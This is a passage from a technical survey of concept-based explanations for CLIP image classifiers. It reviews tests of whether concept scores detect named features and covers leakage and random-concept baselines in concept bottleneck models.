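This may be right, but the experiment needs a control with false attributes. Adding any phrase to an ordinary regression either improves the copy of the image vector or leaves it unchanged. A better copy brings Z-CBM closer to CLIP's own predictions, whether or not the phrase is true of the bird. If attributes from a different species helped nearly as much, the gain would come from having more vectors. The intervention also differs from the radiologist's correction in a concept bottleneck model, where the user sets a concept's value. In Z-CBM, the user supplies a phrase and the regression sets its weight.

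### Measuring influence with a small push

A researcher can test a concept's effect by adding slightly more of it instead of deleting it. Yamauchi and colleagues did this with FaithTrace and found that phrases matching a picture often do not support its predicted class.

FaithTrace explains ordinary image classifiers, which have no text encoder. It first learns a linear map $h$ from the classifier's internal vector $z$ to CLIP's image space, where it can compare $h(z)$ with a phrase $t$. It then finds the direction $u_t$ in which a small change to $z$ would increase that similarity fastest. The influence of the phrase on class $c$ is the directional derivative

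$$I_c(t,x) = \nabla g_c(z)\cdot u_t$$

where $g_c(z)$ is the classifier's score for $c$. A positive value means that making the vector slightly more like "orange plumage" raises the score for brambling.

The candidates for each prediction were 100 phrases from GPT-3.5 and 30 from a model that could see the picture. When Yamauchi and colleagues picked one at random, its influence was negative in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the classifier. Language models had written these phrases specifically for the predicted class, so a sensible description of a class does not necessarily support that class in the classifier.

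If the phrases had been irrelevant, about half of the influences should have been negative. The larger share suggests that moving the vector towards almost any text tends to hurt the class that is already winning. An experiment with larger pushes supports this. In four of the five classifiers, moving the vector towards random candidate phrases lowered the classifier's confidence on average, and so did moving it away from them. A drop in confidence after moving away from a phrase is therefore weak evidence on its own that the classifier relied on that phrase. Moving towards the phrases chosen by FaithTrace raised confidence, and moving away from them lowered it more than moving away from random phrases did.

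FaithTrace can suggest explanations for mistakes. When a classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron, the method returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training pictures of that heron show wetlands. Replacing the background in the photograph would directly test whether the wetland caused the mistake. The derivative cannot test this, because it measures how *more* wetland would change the score, not how the wetland already in the picture affected it.

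Yamauchi and colleagues did not apply FaithTrace to zero-shot CLIP classifiers, and the formula would behave oddly there. With a class score of $v\cdot t_c$, pushing the image vector towards a phrase $t$ changes the score in proportion to

$$t\cdot t_c - (v\cdot t)(v\cdot t_c)$$

Cosines between images and matching texts are around 0.3, so the second term is about 0.09. The first term compares two texts, and such cosines average about 0.7 in the CLIP model that EZPC used. The result would therefore depend mostly on how similar the phrase is to the class name, and hardly at all on the image.

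### Editing the wedding descriptions

A user can also test a text-based classifier by editing its descriptions. Menon and Vondrick noticed that both CLIP and their own classifier favoured Western weddings. GPT-3's wedding descriptions mostly had the groom in a tuxedo. They kept the original list of descriptions and made four more for weddings in Western Africa, China, Japan and northern India, replacing Western details with local counterparts, such as "tuxedo" with "dashiki" in the West African list.

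They collected ten photographs for each of the four traditions, added "wedding" to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and removed "bridegroom" because it overlapped with "wedding". With the five lists, the classifier recognised the four traditions much more accurately than CLIP did using only the word "wedding".

The edit was useful, but it changed two things at once. The new lists mention different clothes, and "wedding" now has five lists that an image can match, while every other class has one. Adding four lists of random garments instead would show how much the extra lists contributed by number alone. It would also help to measure how often the new classifier labels other images as weddings, such as a photograph of a woman in a kimono at a tea ceremony.

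### Adding the Eastern Bluebird

Pham and colleagues edited their bird classifier, PEEB, to add a species. They gave it a photograph of an Eastern Bluebird, which is not among the 200 CUB species, and PEEB classified it as an Indigo Bunting, another blue bird. They then created a class for the bluebird by copying the bunting's 12 descriptions and rewriting those for the throat and wings, based on a birdwatching website that describes a blue bird with a rusty or brick-red throat and breast. With the new class, PEEB classified the photograph as an Eastern Bluebird, and the match score for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74.

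The other ten descriptions are identical, so they add the same amount to both classes' scores. The choice between bluebird and bunting depends only on the two rewritten phrases, so PEEB's explanation of why it preferred one class to the other is exact in this case. Menon and Vondrick's charts rarely allow this, because their description lists for different classes do not match item for item.

The demonstration uses a single photograph, and PEEB gave the winning class a probability of only 4.45%, about nine times an equal share among 201 classes. Pham and colleagues describe the species as unseen, but the image collection they built for training covers nearly every known bird species, so PEEB's training may have included bluebird images paired with GPT-4's descriptions. They do not report whether PEEB still recognises Indigo Buntings after the edit, or what happens if the new class's description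 specifies a green throat.

### Control over a classifier and faithful explanations

Both edits changed a classifier's behaviour without retraining. But an edit creates a new classifier, whose behaviour is poor evidence of why the old one made a particular prediction.

If the original classifier labels a photograph "wedding" and shows a long bar for "a groom wearing a tuxedo", the explanation is faithful only if that description helped "wedding" win. Adding a list with a kimono, and finding that the classifier now recognises Japanese weddings, shows that the new text matches those photographs. The original label could still have come entirely from the word "wedding" in every prompt. A test of the original explanation would delete the tuxedo description from the original list and check whether "wedding" loses its lead over the next class on photographs of grooms in tuxedos.

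The edit may also work for a reason its words don't suggest. For example, "kimono" could bring the class vector closer to anything Japanese, including temples and gardens in the background. Successful edits can also be unrepresentative, since Pham and colleagues had to search for corrections that PEEB responded to properly.

An edit gives better evidence about meaning when the researcher predicts its effect and checks it on many pictures. If "kimono" refers to the garment, adding it to a description should raise the score for pictures of Japanese weddings where the couple wear kimonos, and raise it much less for pictures of Japanese weddings where they wear Western dress. Replacing "kimono" with another word associated with Japan, such as "temple", should not produce the same pattern.

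## Tests of whether a concept score detects the named feature

The "red comb" score can change a prediction even if it has little to do with combs. It might respond to the general look of a hen, or to anything red in the picture. To test whether the score detects combs, researchers can compare it with labels people gave the same pictures, or change the comb in a picture and see whether the score changes.

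### Comparison with human labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, checked the concept labels of three models against the annotations of CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labelled for 39 traits, such as "eyeglasses". Shapes3d contains computer-drawn scenes of one object each, labelled for 42 concepts that cover the colours of the floor, wall and object and the object's size and shape.

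Besides CLIP, the tests covered Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects that match a text, and LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. Precision is the share of a model's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds.

| Precision / recall (%) | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
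| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

Picking one value at random for each of the five properties in Shapes3d would give roughly 12% on both measures, so LLaVA's scores were close to chance and CLIP's were not much better. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn scenes differ too much from the models' training pictures, since their training must have included words for colours and shapes. The vocabulary may also contribute to the low scores, because it has eight sizes, from "miniscule" to "enormous", and a person without a key could not say where "slightly big" ends and "big" begins.

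The good results on birds call for some caution for two reasons. First, LLaVA's prompt began with the class name, so LLaVA could have answered that a cardinal has a red crown without using the picture. Second, the researchers trained a logistic regression for each concept to turn CLIP's similarities into yes-or-no answers, a step that a zero-shot classifier doesn't have.

The later paper *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) measures CLIP's raw scores more directly. It includes LaBo, a model that uses the similarity between a picture and each phrase as its concept scores. The paper reports AUC, the probability that a random picture that has the concept gets a higher score than a random one that lacks it. AUC requires no threshold for counting a concept as present, and guessing gives 0.5. LaBo's average AUC was 0.66 on birds, 0.66 on faces, 0.72 on Shapes3d and 0.57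 on a set of skin lesions. At 0.66, a bird that lacks a feature gets a higher score than a bird that has it about a third of the time.

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a similar check on Z-CBM, which explains a picture with phrases from a large bank. They replaced the bank with 312 human-annotated bird attributes. Z-CBM's concept accuracy was 60.49%, against 71.61% for a concept bottleneck model trained on the labels and 45.61% for CDM, a CLIP-based model that also needs training. Z-CBM therefore does fairly well for a method without training, but these percentages are a weak guide to how far to trust any single concept, because most attributes are absent from most birds. In the 112-attribute version of CUB, about 20% of the values are positive, so a program that always answered "absent" would be right about 80% of the time.

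### Correcting CLIP with a few expert labels

*Concepts Worth Having* also proposes a remedy, VH-CBM, which uses CLIP's image vectors but does not rely on their similarity to phrases. For each concept, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the concept's value for a new picture from labelled pictures with nearby vectors and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. VH-CBM can use these uncertainty estimates to choose which concepts an expert should label next.

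With 340 labelled pictures (7% of the training pictures for birds and 4.8% for skin lesions), VH-CBM reached an AUC of 0.92 on birds and 0.88 on lesions, compared with 0.66 and 0.57 for LaBo. Its probabilities were also closer to the true frequencies, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 for LaBo. CLIP's image vectors evidently contain a lot of information about these concepts that similarity to a phrase doesn't capture.

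VH-CBM may not determine the colour of a wing from the wing itself. Images with nearby vectors tend to show similar birds, so the method could recognise the kind of bird and assign it the attributes of similar birds. Comparing its scores with labels cannot rule this out, because those attributes will usually be correct.

### Errors in the human labels

CUB's attribute labels contain mistakes. For 17 attributes, *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels on single photographs with Koh and colleagues' majority vote for the species. Where the majority vote assigned an attribute to a species, only 57.5% of the photograph labels agreed. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a photograph may not show a bird's belly and a bird may differ from others of its species, but labels this inconsistent are an unreliable basis for judging a model.

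A model that matched the photograph labels perfectly would reproduce the annotators' mistakes. The species labels contain fewer mistakes, but a model can match them just by recognising the species.

An example in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) shows how label errors can be mistaken for model errors. The photograph is of a bird with a black head and an orange body. The model attended to the black plumage and predicted a black crown, which did not match the CUB label. The paper calls this a colour error by the model, but its own description of the bird suggests that the label is more likely to be wrong than the prediction.

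CelebA has a different problem because some of its concepts, such as "attractive", "young" and "big nose", are subjective. A mismatch between a model's score and an annotator's label for these concepts is not necessarily a detection error. Shapes3d avoids both problems because the program that drew the scenes also supplied the labels.

### Hiding the named part

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested which part of an image a concept prediction depends on. They covered the part that the concept names and measured how much the prediction for that concept changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they covered a part belonging to another concept. If a model predicts tail colour from the tail, that prediction should change when the tail is covered but not when the beak is.

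For birds, the cover was a black disc with a radius of 30% of the picture's width, leaving out any area closer to another part of the bird. Filling the disc with an average colour instead gave similar results.

| Average change in the concept prediction | Named part hidden | Other part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model, drawn shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Concept bottleneck model, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
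| Concept bottleneck model, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free model, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |

When Raman and colleagues hid parts of birds, the choice of part made almost no difference. In one example the model still predicted the colour of a hidden tail, and the researchers think such models infer it from the head or body. The label-free model is the closest of these to a zero-shot classifier, because it learns its concept scores from CLIP's similarities.

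The effect of hiding the named part is small partly because the average includes concepts that the bird lacks. Covering a black crown removes no red, so the "red crown" prediction should stay low. But this does not explain why hiding the wrong part had nearly the same effect, when it should have had none. The result for drawn shapes shows that the test can detect a difference between hiding the named part and hiding the wrong one.

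The shapes in those drawings varied independently, but the parts of a bird tend to vary together. A bird with a black back often has a black tail too, so training rarely penalises a model for using the back's colour to predict the tail's. Raman and colleagues prove that when a concept is strongly correlated with enough other concepts, a model can predict it with low error from those concepts alone.

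### Replacing one feature

A bird with a black disc over its tail looks like nothing in the training data, and a model may react to the disc itself. Bader and colleagues avoided this problem by generating realistic pictures of birds with one feature replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator prompted for such a bird tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, so they generated two pictures in parallel, one of the jay and one of some bird with a yellow crown. The process averages the two pictures where they are similar and gradually weakens this averaging so that the final pictures can differ.

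A question-answering model and human annotators then removed the failures. The resulting dataset, SUB, has 38,400 pictures of 33 species, and people judged 98.9% of the replaced attributes correct.

To test vision-language models, Bader and colleagues compared each picture with every option for the replaced attribute (for example, all the crown colours) and with "none". They took the option with the highest similarity as the model's answer.

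| Answer (% of pictures) | The new attribute | The removed attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 39.2 | 26.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.5 | 26.8 |
| SigLIP 400M | 45.7 | 18.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8 | 22.4 |
| Guessing | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| People | 92.4 | 2.7 |

This test gives the most direct evidence on zero-shot concept scores, because it uses the same similarities that a bar chart displays. CLIP chose the new attribute about four times as often as it would by guessing, so its scores respond to the named features. In more than a quarter of the pictures, though, it chose the old attribute, which was no longer there. In such a case, the chart for a jay whose crown had been changed from blue to yellow would show "blue crown" as the longest bar.

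CLIP may do this because it recognises the species and associates it with a blue crown. Or it may detect the blue of the wings without linking the colour to the right part. Testing it on pictures of birds where the removed colour appears nowhere else on the body would help to separate these explanations.

Models trained on concept labels did no better. One version of Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model correctly predicted 96.7% of the concepts on ordinary CUB photographs, but on SUB it detected the new attribute in 40.8% of cases and still reported the removed one in 48.4%. Training that version on concept labels for individual photographs instead of whole species lowered detection of the new attribute to 32.8%. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck model returned the same concept list as for a normal blue jay.

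How often a model reports removed attributes has to be interpreted together with how often it detects new ones. One model never reported a removed attribute, which looks perfect on the first measure, but it detected the new attribute in only 0.39% of cases because it rarely reported any attribute.

### Heat maps

A heat map shows which areas of a picture match a concept or contribute to its score. Ozdemir and colleagues used heat maps to check the concepts of EZPC, which explains CLIP's predictions through learned directions. They divided each picture into a 7×7 grid and scored every cell for a concept. In photographs of indigo buntings, the highest-scoring cell lay on the bird 96.7% of the time for "a blue-gray body" and 1.7% of the time for "a red face".

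This is weak evidence that EZPC finds the right part. The table covers one species, and Ozdemir and colleagues picked both concepts by hand. They used an outline of the whole bird, so a peak on the foot would count as a hit for "a red face". Any concept that responds to birds in general could also score highly, and always guessing the centre of the picture might work well too, since photographers tend to put the bird there.

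The 1.7% is also hard to interpret. Indigo buntings have no red face, and the method sets negative values to zero, so many of these maps may have been nearly blank, with no meaningful peak. The comparison shows that a concept produces activation when it fits the bird and not otherwise, but it doesn't test whether the activation is in the right place. Even for the blue-gray body, only 51% of the activation fell on the bird.

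A better comparison would use two concepts that both describe the bird, such as "blue head" and "dark wings", and check whether each concept's map peaks on the part it names. The grid would still limit this test, because a beak can be much smaller than one cell. EZPC's maps also treat every cell separately, whereas CLIP combines the cells with weights that depend on the picture, so a bright cell may have contributed little to the score.

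Studies that use outlines of parts report much poorer localisation. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measured the share of the heat map that falls inside the annotated region. The share was around 40% for standard bottleneck models on CUB, despite high concept accuracy, and lower on two datasets of object parts. The choice of heat-map method changed the numbers and sometimes the ranking of the models, so the method itself can cause a poor map.

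Small parts are the hardest for models to locate. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), three existing models located the correct region between 38.8% and 52.1% of the time when that region covered less than 1% of the image. A model trained on images with the regions marked did so 83.8% of the time. Many features that distinguish bird species, such as eye rings and beak shapes, are about this small.

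*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared models trained on concept labels assigned to each species with models trained on labels assigned to each photograph. With species labels, the model scored concepts about the body, wings and tail mostly from the head. With photograph labels, the peaks were spread more evenly over the right parts. The photograph labels were noisier but gave better localisation, probably because they vary between birds of one species and so cannot be predicted from the species alone.

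### Negation, position and number

Descriptions that use negation are hard for CLIP even when the feature is large and clear. For a phrase like "no visible tail", the score must fall when a tail appears. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) asked models to match a picture to one of four captions that differed in what they affirmed and denied. Most models did no better or only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The best result was 39%, from the original CLIP rather than a newer model such as SigLIP.

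One explanation is that CLIP had little chance to learn from its training captions that "no tail" and "tail" describe different pictures. People seldom write about what a photograph does not show. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that many of those captions do not match their pictures.

If CLIP largely ignores "no", we can't reliably tell whether a concept is present by comparing prompts such as "a hen with a red comb" and "a hen with no red comb" and choosing the one with the higher score, because the difference between the scores has little to do with combs.

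CLIP's weakness with negation may be fixable without retraining. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found a direction in CLIP's vector space associated with negation. Shifting CLIP's representations along it made the model respond better to negated texts. Classifiers that compare unshifted text vectors with the picture do not get this benefit.

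Tests of attribute binding, which means connecting a property with the right object, give mixed results. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) drew heat maps for texts that single out one object by an attribute. The maps located the right object fairly well with colour words but made mistakes with "big" and "small", and adding a word for left or right did not change them. A high score for "white stripe above the eye" could therefore come from a white stripe somewhere else on the head.

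Descriptions with numbers, such as "two long tail feathers", need a separate test. If a researcher edits one feather out of the image and the score stays the same, the score responds to long tail feathers but not to how many there are.

### A protocol for one concept in one photograph

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "hen" and gives "red comb" a high score. The test is whether that score depends on the comb in the photograph.

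The researcher first outlines the comb and recolours it a dull brown, which tests the word "red". To test "comb", the researcher would remove it and fill in the background, because a black patch in the shape of a comb would still show that there was one. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which uses edits to test explanations that models write in words, follows a similar rule of changing the closest attribute and not the whole object, unless that is necessary. If a generative program makes the edit, the researcher should paste only the outlined area back into the original, so that all other pixels stay the same.

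Next come the control edits. The researcher places the same outline at 19 other spots, on the hen and around it, and shifts the colours there by the same amount. Let $x$ be the original photograph, $x_{\text{comb}}$ the version with the brown comb and $x_1$ to $x_{19}$ the controls. The net effect of the comb on the score of description $d$ is

$$E(d) = \big[\phi(d,x) - \phi(d,x_{\text{comb}})\big] - \frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\big[\phi(d,x) - \phi(d,x_k)\big]$$

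The second term removes the general effect of editing a patch of that size. If the location of the edit made no difference, the comb edit would cause the largest of the 20 drops only one time in 20.

A positive effect is still ambiguous, because a hen without a red comb looks less like a hen and every prompt contains the word "hen". The same pictures should therefore also be scored against the bare name and against another description. Here is a possible result, with invented numbers:

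| Text | Original | Brown comb | Average of controls | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hen, which has a red comb | 0.310 | 0.296 | 0.307 | 0.011 |
| hen, which has yellow feet | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.298 | 0.007 |
| hen | 0.305 | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.006 |

The "red comb" score fell by 0.011 more than under the control edits. But the score for the name alone fell by 0.006, and the score for yellow feet fell by 0.007, although the feet were not edited. Only about 0.004 or 0.005 of the effect is specific to the words "red comb", so a researcher who looked only at the first row would overestimate the evidence for the concept by more than a factor of two.

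Another edit tests whether the "red comb" score detects a red comb or just the colour red. The researcher leaves the comb brown and paints a patch of the same size on the barn door in the comb's original red. If the score recovers, it depends on the colour regardless of its location.

If the comb makes no difference to the score, it may be too small for the model to detect. CLIP ViT-B/32 shrinks each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. A comb that covers 1% of the picture takes up about 500 pixels, or half of one square. Repeating the test on a close-up would show whether size is the problem.

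A single photograph may be unusual, so the researcher should repeat the test on many hens and report how often the comb edit had the largest effect. The reverse edit is also worth trying. If the "red comb" score detects red combs, adding one to a duck should raise the score more than adding a red patch to the duck's back.

Finally, the researcher runs the whole classifier on the photograph with the brown comb. If the "red comb" score drops and "hen" keeps nearly all of its lead over "turkey", the score detects the comb, but the comb did not decide the label.

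## Random-concept tests on models with a trained final layer

Menon and Vondrick's classifier gets from concept scores to classes by plain averaging, without training. Many systems keep the concept scores but learn how much each one should count, using labelled pictures of every class. The score of class $c$ is then

$$s(c,x) = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{cj}\, g_j(x)$$

where $g_j(x)$ is the score of concept $j$, $W_{cj}$ is its trained weight for the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. The explanation lists the largest products $W_{cj}\,g_j(x)$.

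Debole and colleagues compare three such systems, which differ in where the concept scores come from. LaBo directly uses CLIP's similarity between the picture and each phrase. Label-free CBM trains a layer on top of an image network to reproduce CLIP's similarities, so it can explain networks other than CLIP. VLG-CBM trains a similar layer on yes-or-no labels from the object detector Grounding DINO. All three can take their phrases from a language model.

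Training the final layer makes meaningful concept descriptions less necessary for classification. WaffleCLIP's random strings work only alongside a class name that CLIP already knows. A trained final layer doesn't need a class name, because it learns from labelled images which patterns of scores go with which class. It receives only the scores, so it doesn't use the concepts' names.

### Leakage

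Leakage is class information that concept scores carry beyond what the concepts' names mean. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a celebrity is male. Its score for "young" also reflects whether a basketball team's name appears in the photograph. The model could still be right about who is young. If the score were 0.81 with a team name and 0.79 without one, both would mean "young", but the final layer could use the difference to predict whether the celebrity is male.

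High concept accuracy therefore does not rule out leakage. To measure it, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly their human labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the human labels and the other using the model's scores. They repeat this for every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$ and compare the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

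$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\left(F_\ell^{\text{model}} - F_\ell^{\text{human}},\, 0\right)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left(1 - F_\ell^{\text{human}}\right)}$$

Suppose a classifier using the ten least relevant concepts gets an F1 of 0.10 with human labels and 0.60 with the model's scores. The scores then contain a lot of class information that the concepts do not. LEAK is 0 if the scores never give a higher F1 than the labels and 1 if they always allow perfect classification.

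The measure needs human concept labels, which Label-free CBM and LaBo were designed to avoid. It also counts some harmless information as leakage. For example, a score that rises with the redness of a comb may separate two breeds better than a yes-or-no label, even though the score measures exactly what its name suggests.

### Rebuilding a classifier from arbitrary concepts

Let $z$ be the image vector, with $d$ coordinates, and let the $k$ concept vectors be the rows of a matrix $C$. The concept scores are then $Cz$. Now take any linear classifier trained directly on the image vectors, without concepts, which gives a class the score $w\cdot z + b$. If $k = d$ and no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others, $C$ has an inverse, and the final layer can use the weights

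$$\tilde{w} = (C^{\top})^{-1} w, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \tilde{w}\cdot(Cz) = w\cdot z$$

With the same constant $b$, the two models give every picture the same score. Repeating this for each class reproduces the whole classifier. If there are more than $d$ concepts, the final layer can set the extra weights to zero.

In an example with two coordinates, let the hen classifier be $w = (1.0, 0.4)$, and let the concept vectors be (0.8, 0.6) for "tax return" and (0.6, 0.8) for "wet cement". Twice the first concept vector minus the second equals $w$, so the bottleneck model can recognise hens exactly as well as the original classifier by doubling the "tax return" score and subtracting the "wet cement" score. Its chart would add up correctly and show "tax return" as the main reason for "hen".

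CLIP ViT-B/32 vectors have 512 coordinates, so a final layer that uses an image's similarity to 512 phrases can reproduce any linear classifier on the image vectors, as long as the phrases' vectors are linearly independent. The phrases can be about any subject. Training may not find the exact weights, especially if it penalises large ones.

### Random sets smaller than the embedding

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a result for smaller sets. They draw the coordinates of the $k$ concept vectors at random from a standard normal distribution and choose the final layer that best imitates $w\cdot z + b$. The expected squared error of the imitation, $E(k)$, satisfies

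$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad (k < d), \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad (k \ge d)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the image vectors in any direction. The bound follows from geometry. Combinations of $k$ random vectors fill a random $k$-dimensional part of the space, which contains on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The missing part has an expected squared length of $(1-k/d)\lVert w\rVert^2$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how much it can affect the scores. With 256 random concepts and 512 coordinates, half of the original bound remains.

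Yan, Wang and colleagues had already observed the effect on the CUB birds in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023). They trained a linear layer on CLIP ViT-B/32 similarities, using either attributes from GPT-3 or random groups of one to five English words, such as "boy champagne" and "allied whose acrobat". With 512 phrases, the random words were as accurate as GPT-3's attributes. Reducing the number to 256 made little difference, but at 64 the random words became much less accurate. LaBo uses 10,000 phrases by default for the same birds.

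Yan and colleagues suspect that random words work because their text vectors are nearly perpendicular. That seems doubtful, since CLIP's text vectors tend to point in similar directions, but the vectors only need to be linearly independent for the algebra to work.

Phrases that combine random colours with "wings", such as "lime, navy wings", did worse than random words in large sets and better in small ones. The phrases are so similar that even a large set leaves out directions the classifier needs, but a small set benefits from being related to birds.

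When there are few classes, a small random set of concepts can be enough for high accuracy. With 64 random phrases, Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes. A linear classifier on the full 512 coordinates reached 94.59%. At 64 concepts, the theorem's bound has fallen by only an eighth, but that bound covers every possible linear classifier. Separating ten very different classes takes only a few directions.

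They also compared LaBo's phrases with equally large random sets. LaBo led by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 (90.93% against 89.20%) and 1.1 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but by 12.9 on the bird dataset CUB (65.13% against 52.23%). The content of the phrases therefore matters for birds. However, given the result for coloured wings, some of this lead could come from the phrases' general subject, even if individual scores don't detect the features they are named after.

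### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy is informative only if the model can use few concepts. They measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{cj} \neq 0\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 otherwise. To lower the NEC, they strengthen a penalty on the weights until most are zero, then delete the smallest of the rest. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily check five concepts. These are their results with CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder:

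| Accuracy (%) at NEC = 5 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained random concept layer | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 |
| Label-free CBM | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 |

Random concepts now do much worse than the others on most datasets, but their 18.04% accuracy on ImageNet is still 180 times the rate for guessing. One reason is that the random layer has 4,096 concepts for ImageNet, and training can choose a different small set for each class.

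The limit also depends on the image network. When Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 instead of CLIP on the birds, five random concepts per class gave 68.91% accuracy, well above Label-free CBM's 53.51% and not far below VLG-CBM's 75.79%. The ResNet-18 had probably already learned to separate the species, so almost any direction in its vectors carried information about them.

A low NEC makes short explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in models trained on CUB and counted how many predictions changed. Predictions changed for 49.21% of pictures with Label-free CBM, 81.40% with LaBo and 98.34% with Yan and colleagues' method, so the top five concepts in these models are often not enough to account for the label. The figure for VLG-CBM was 0.12%, but Srivastava and colleagues had already trained it to use about five concepts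 per class, so there was little left to remove. Ozdemir and colleagues did not run this kind of test on EZPC.

### Correct predictions from "bird pizza"

A limit on the number of concepts does not help if a single concept can reveal the class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that this happens in VLG-CBM. They replaced every concept name for the CUB birds with "bird" followed by a random word, as in "bird pizza", and then ran VLG-CBM's official code from the annotation step onward. The word "bird" made Grounding DINO more likely to find a match in some pictures.

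With random concepts, the model came close to the accuracy of the underlying network without a bottleneck (76.67%) while using only one or two concepts per prediction. De Santis and colleagues measure this with the number of contributing concepts (NCC), a variant of NEC. For each picture and class, NCC is the smallest number of concepts that together make up 95% of the total contribution, ignoring signs. With the real concept names, the model also reached nearly full accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5.

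The annotation step causes this. VLG-CBM's language model writes a list of concepts for each species, and Grounding DINO searches for those concepts only in training pictures of that species. If "bird pizza" is only on the cardinal's list, every picture of another species gets the label "no". A network that learns to predict "bird pizza" from these labels has learned to recognise cardinals, so the final layer needs only one weight to classify them.

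VLG-CBM's lead in the table above is therefore weak evidence about its concepts. The random baseline there was an untrained layer, which received no class information through the annotations. A fair baseline would put random names through the same annotation step, and in De Santis and colleagues' test, such names did about as well as real ones.

They then changed VLG-CBM so that Grounding DINO checked every concept in every picture. At an NCC of 5, accuracy was 69.12% with real concepts and only slightly lower with random ones. The concept layer also had trouble learning the new labels. Its AUC on test pictures was only 0.62, even though the test labels also came from Grounding DINO.

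De Santis and colleagues' alternative, M-CBM, uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions that the image network already uses. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each image vector as a sum of a few learned features. GPT-4.1 names each feature from example pictures, then marks the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 pictures from many classes. At an NCC of 5, M-CBM reached 73.70% accuracy and clearly beat random names. It no longer beat them at an NCC of 10 or higher, so leakage can return when the model uses more concepts.

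### Shuffled concept labels

Even a random name can be related to a picture by chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test from November 2026 that removes any such connection. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a photograph of a bus might get the labels of a tulip photograph, and then retrains the models. The shuffled labels keep their usual frequencies and combinations but contain no information about the picture or its class.

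On CIFAR-100, Label-free CBM scored 65.3% with shuffled labels and 64.8% with the true ones. A "hard" bottleneck model, which passes only yes-or-no concept values to the final layer, fell to 1.0% with shuffled labels, the accuracy expected from guessing.

The algebra explains Label-free CBM's result. The dataset has 892 concepts, enough to rebuild any linear classifier on image vectors with up to 892 coordinates. Training on shuffled labels produces arbitrary concept directions, but the final layer can still combine them into the classifier. Label-free CBM also standardises the concept scores before the final layer, which probably makes faint differences between images large enough to use. The hard model's prediction for each concept is the same for every image, so its final layer has no differences to use.

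The test shows that Label-free CBM's final layer would work equally well without the concepts' meaning. It does not show that the real concepts are meaningless. The method normally discards concepts that its concept layer cannot learn, and the researcher had to switch this filter off because it would have removed every shuffled concept.

Correcting the concept values of a normally trained model gives evidence about whether it relies on leaked information. If the final layer uses what the concept names mean, correct values should raise accuracy. In the same study, Label-free CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 of its 143 concepts were set to their correct values, while the hard model's rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. The "correct" values were CLIP's yes-or-no labels, so they include CLIP's mistakes.

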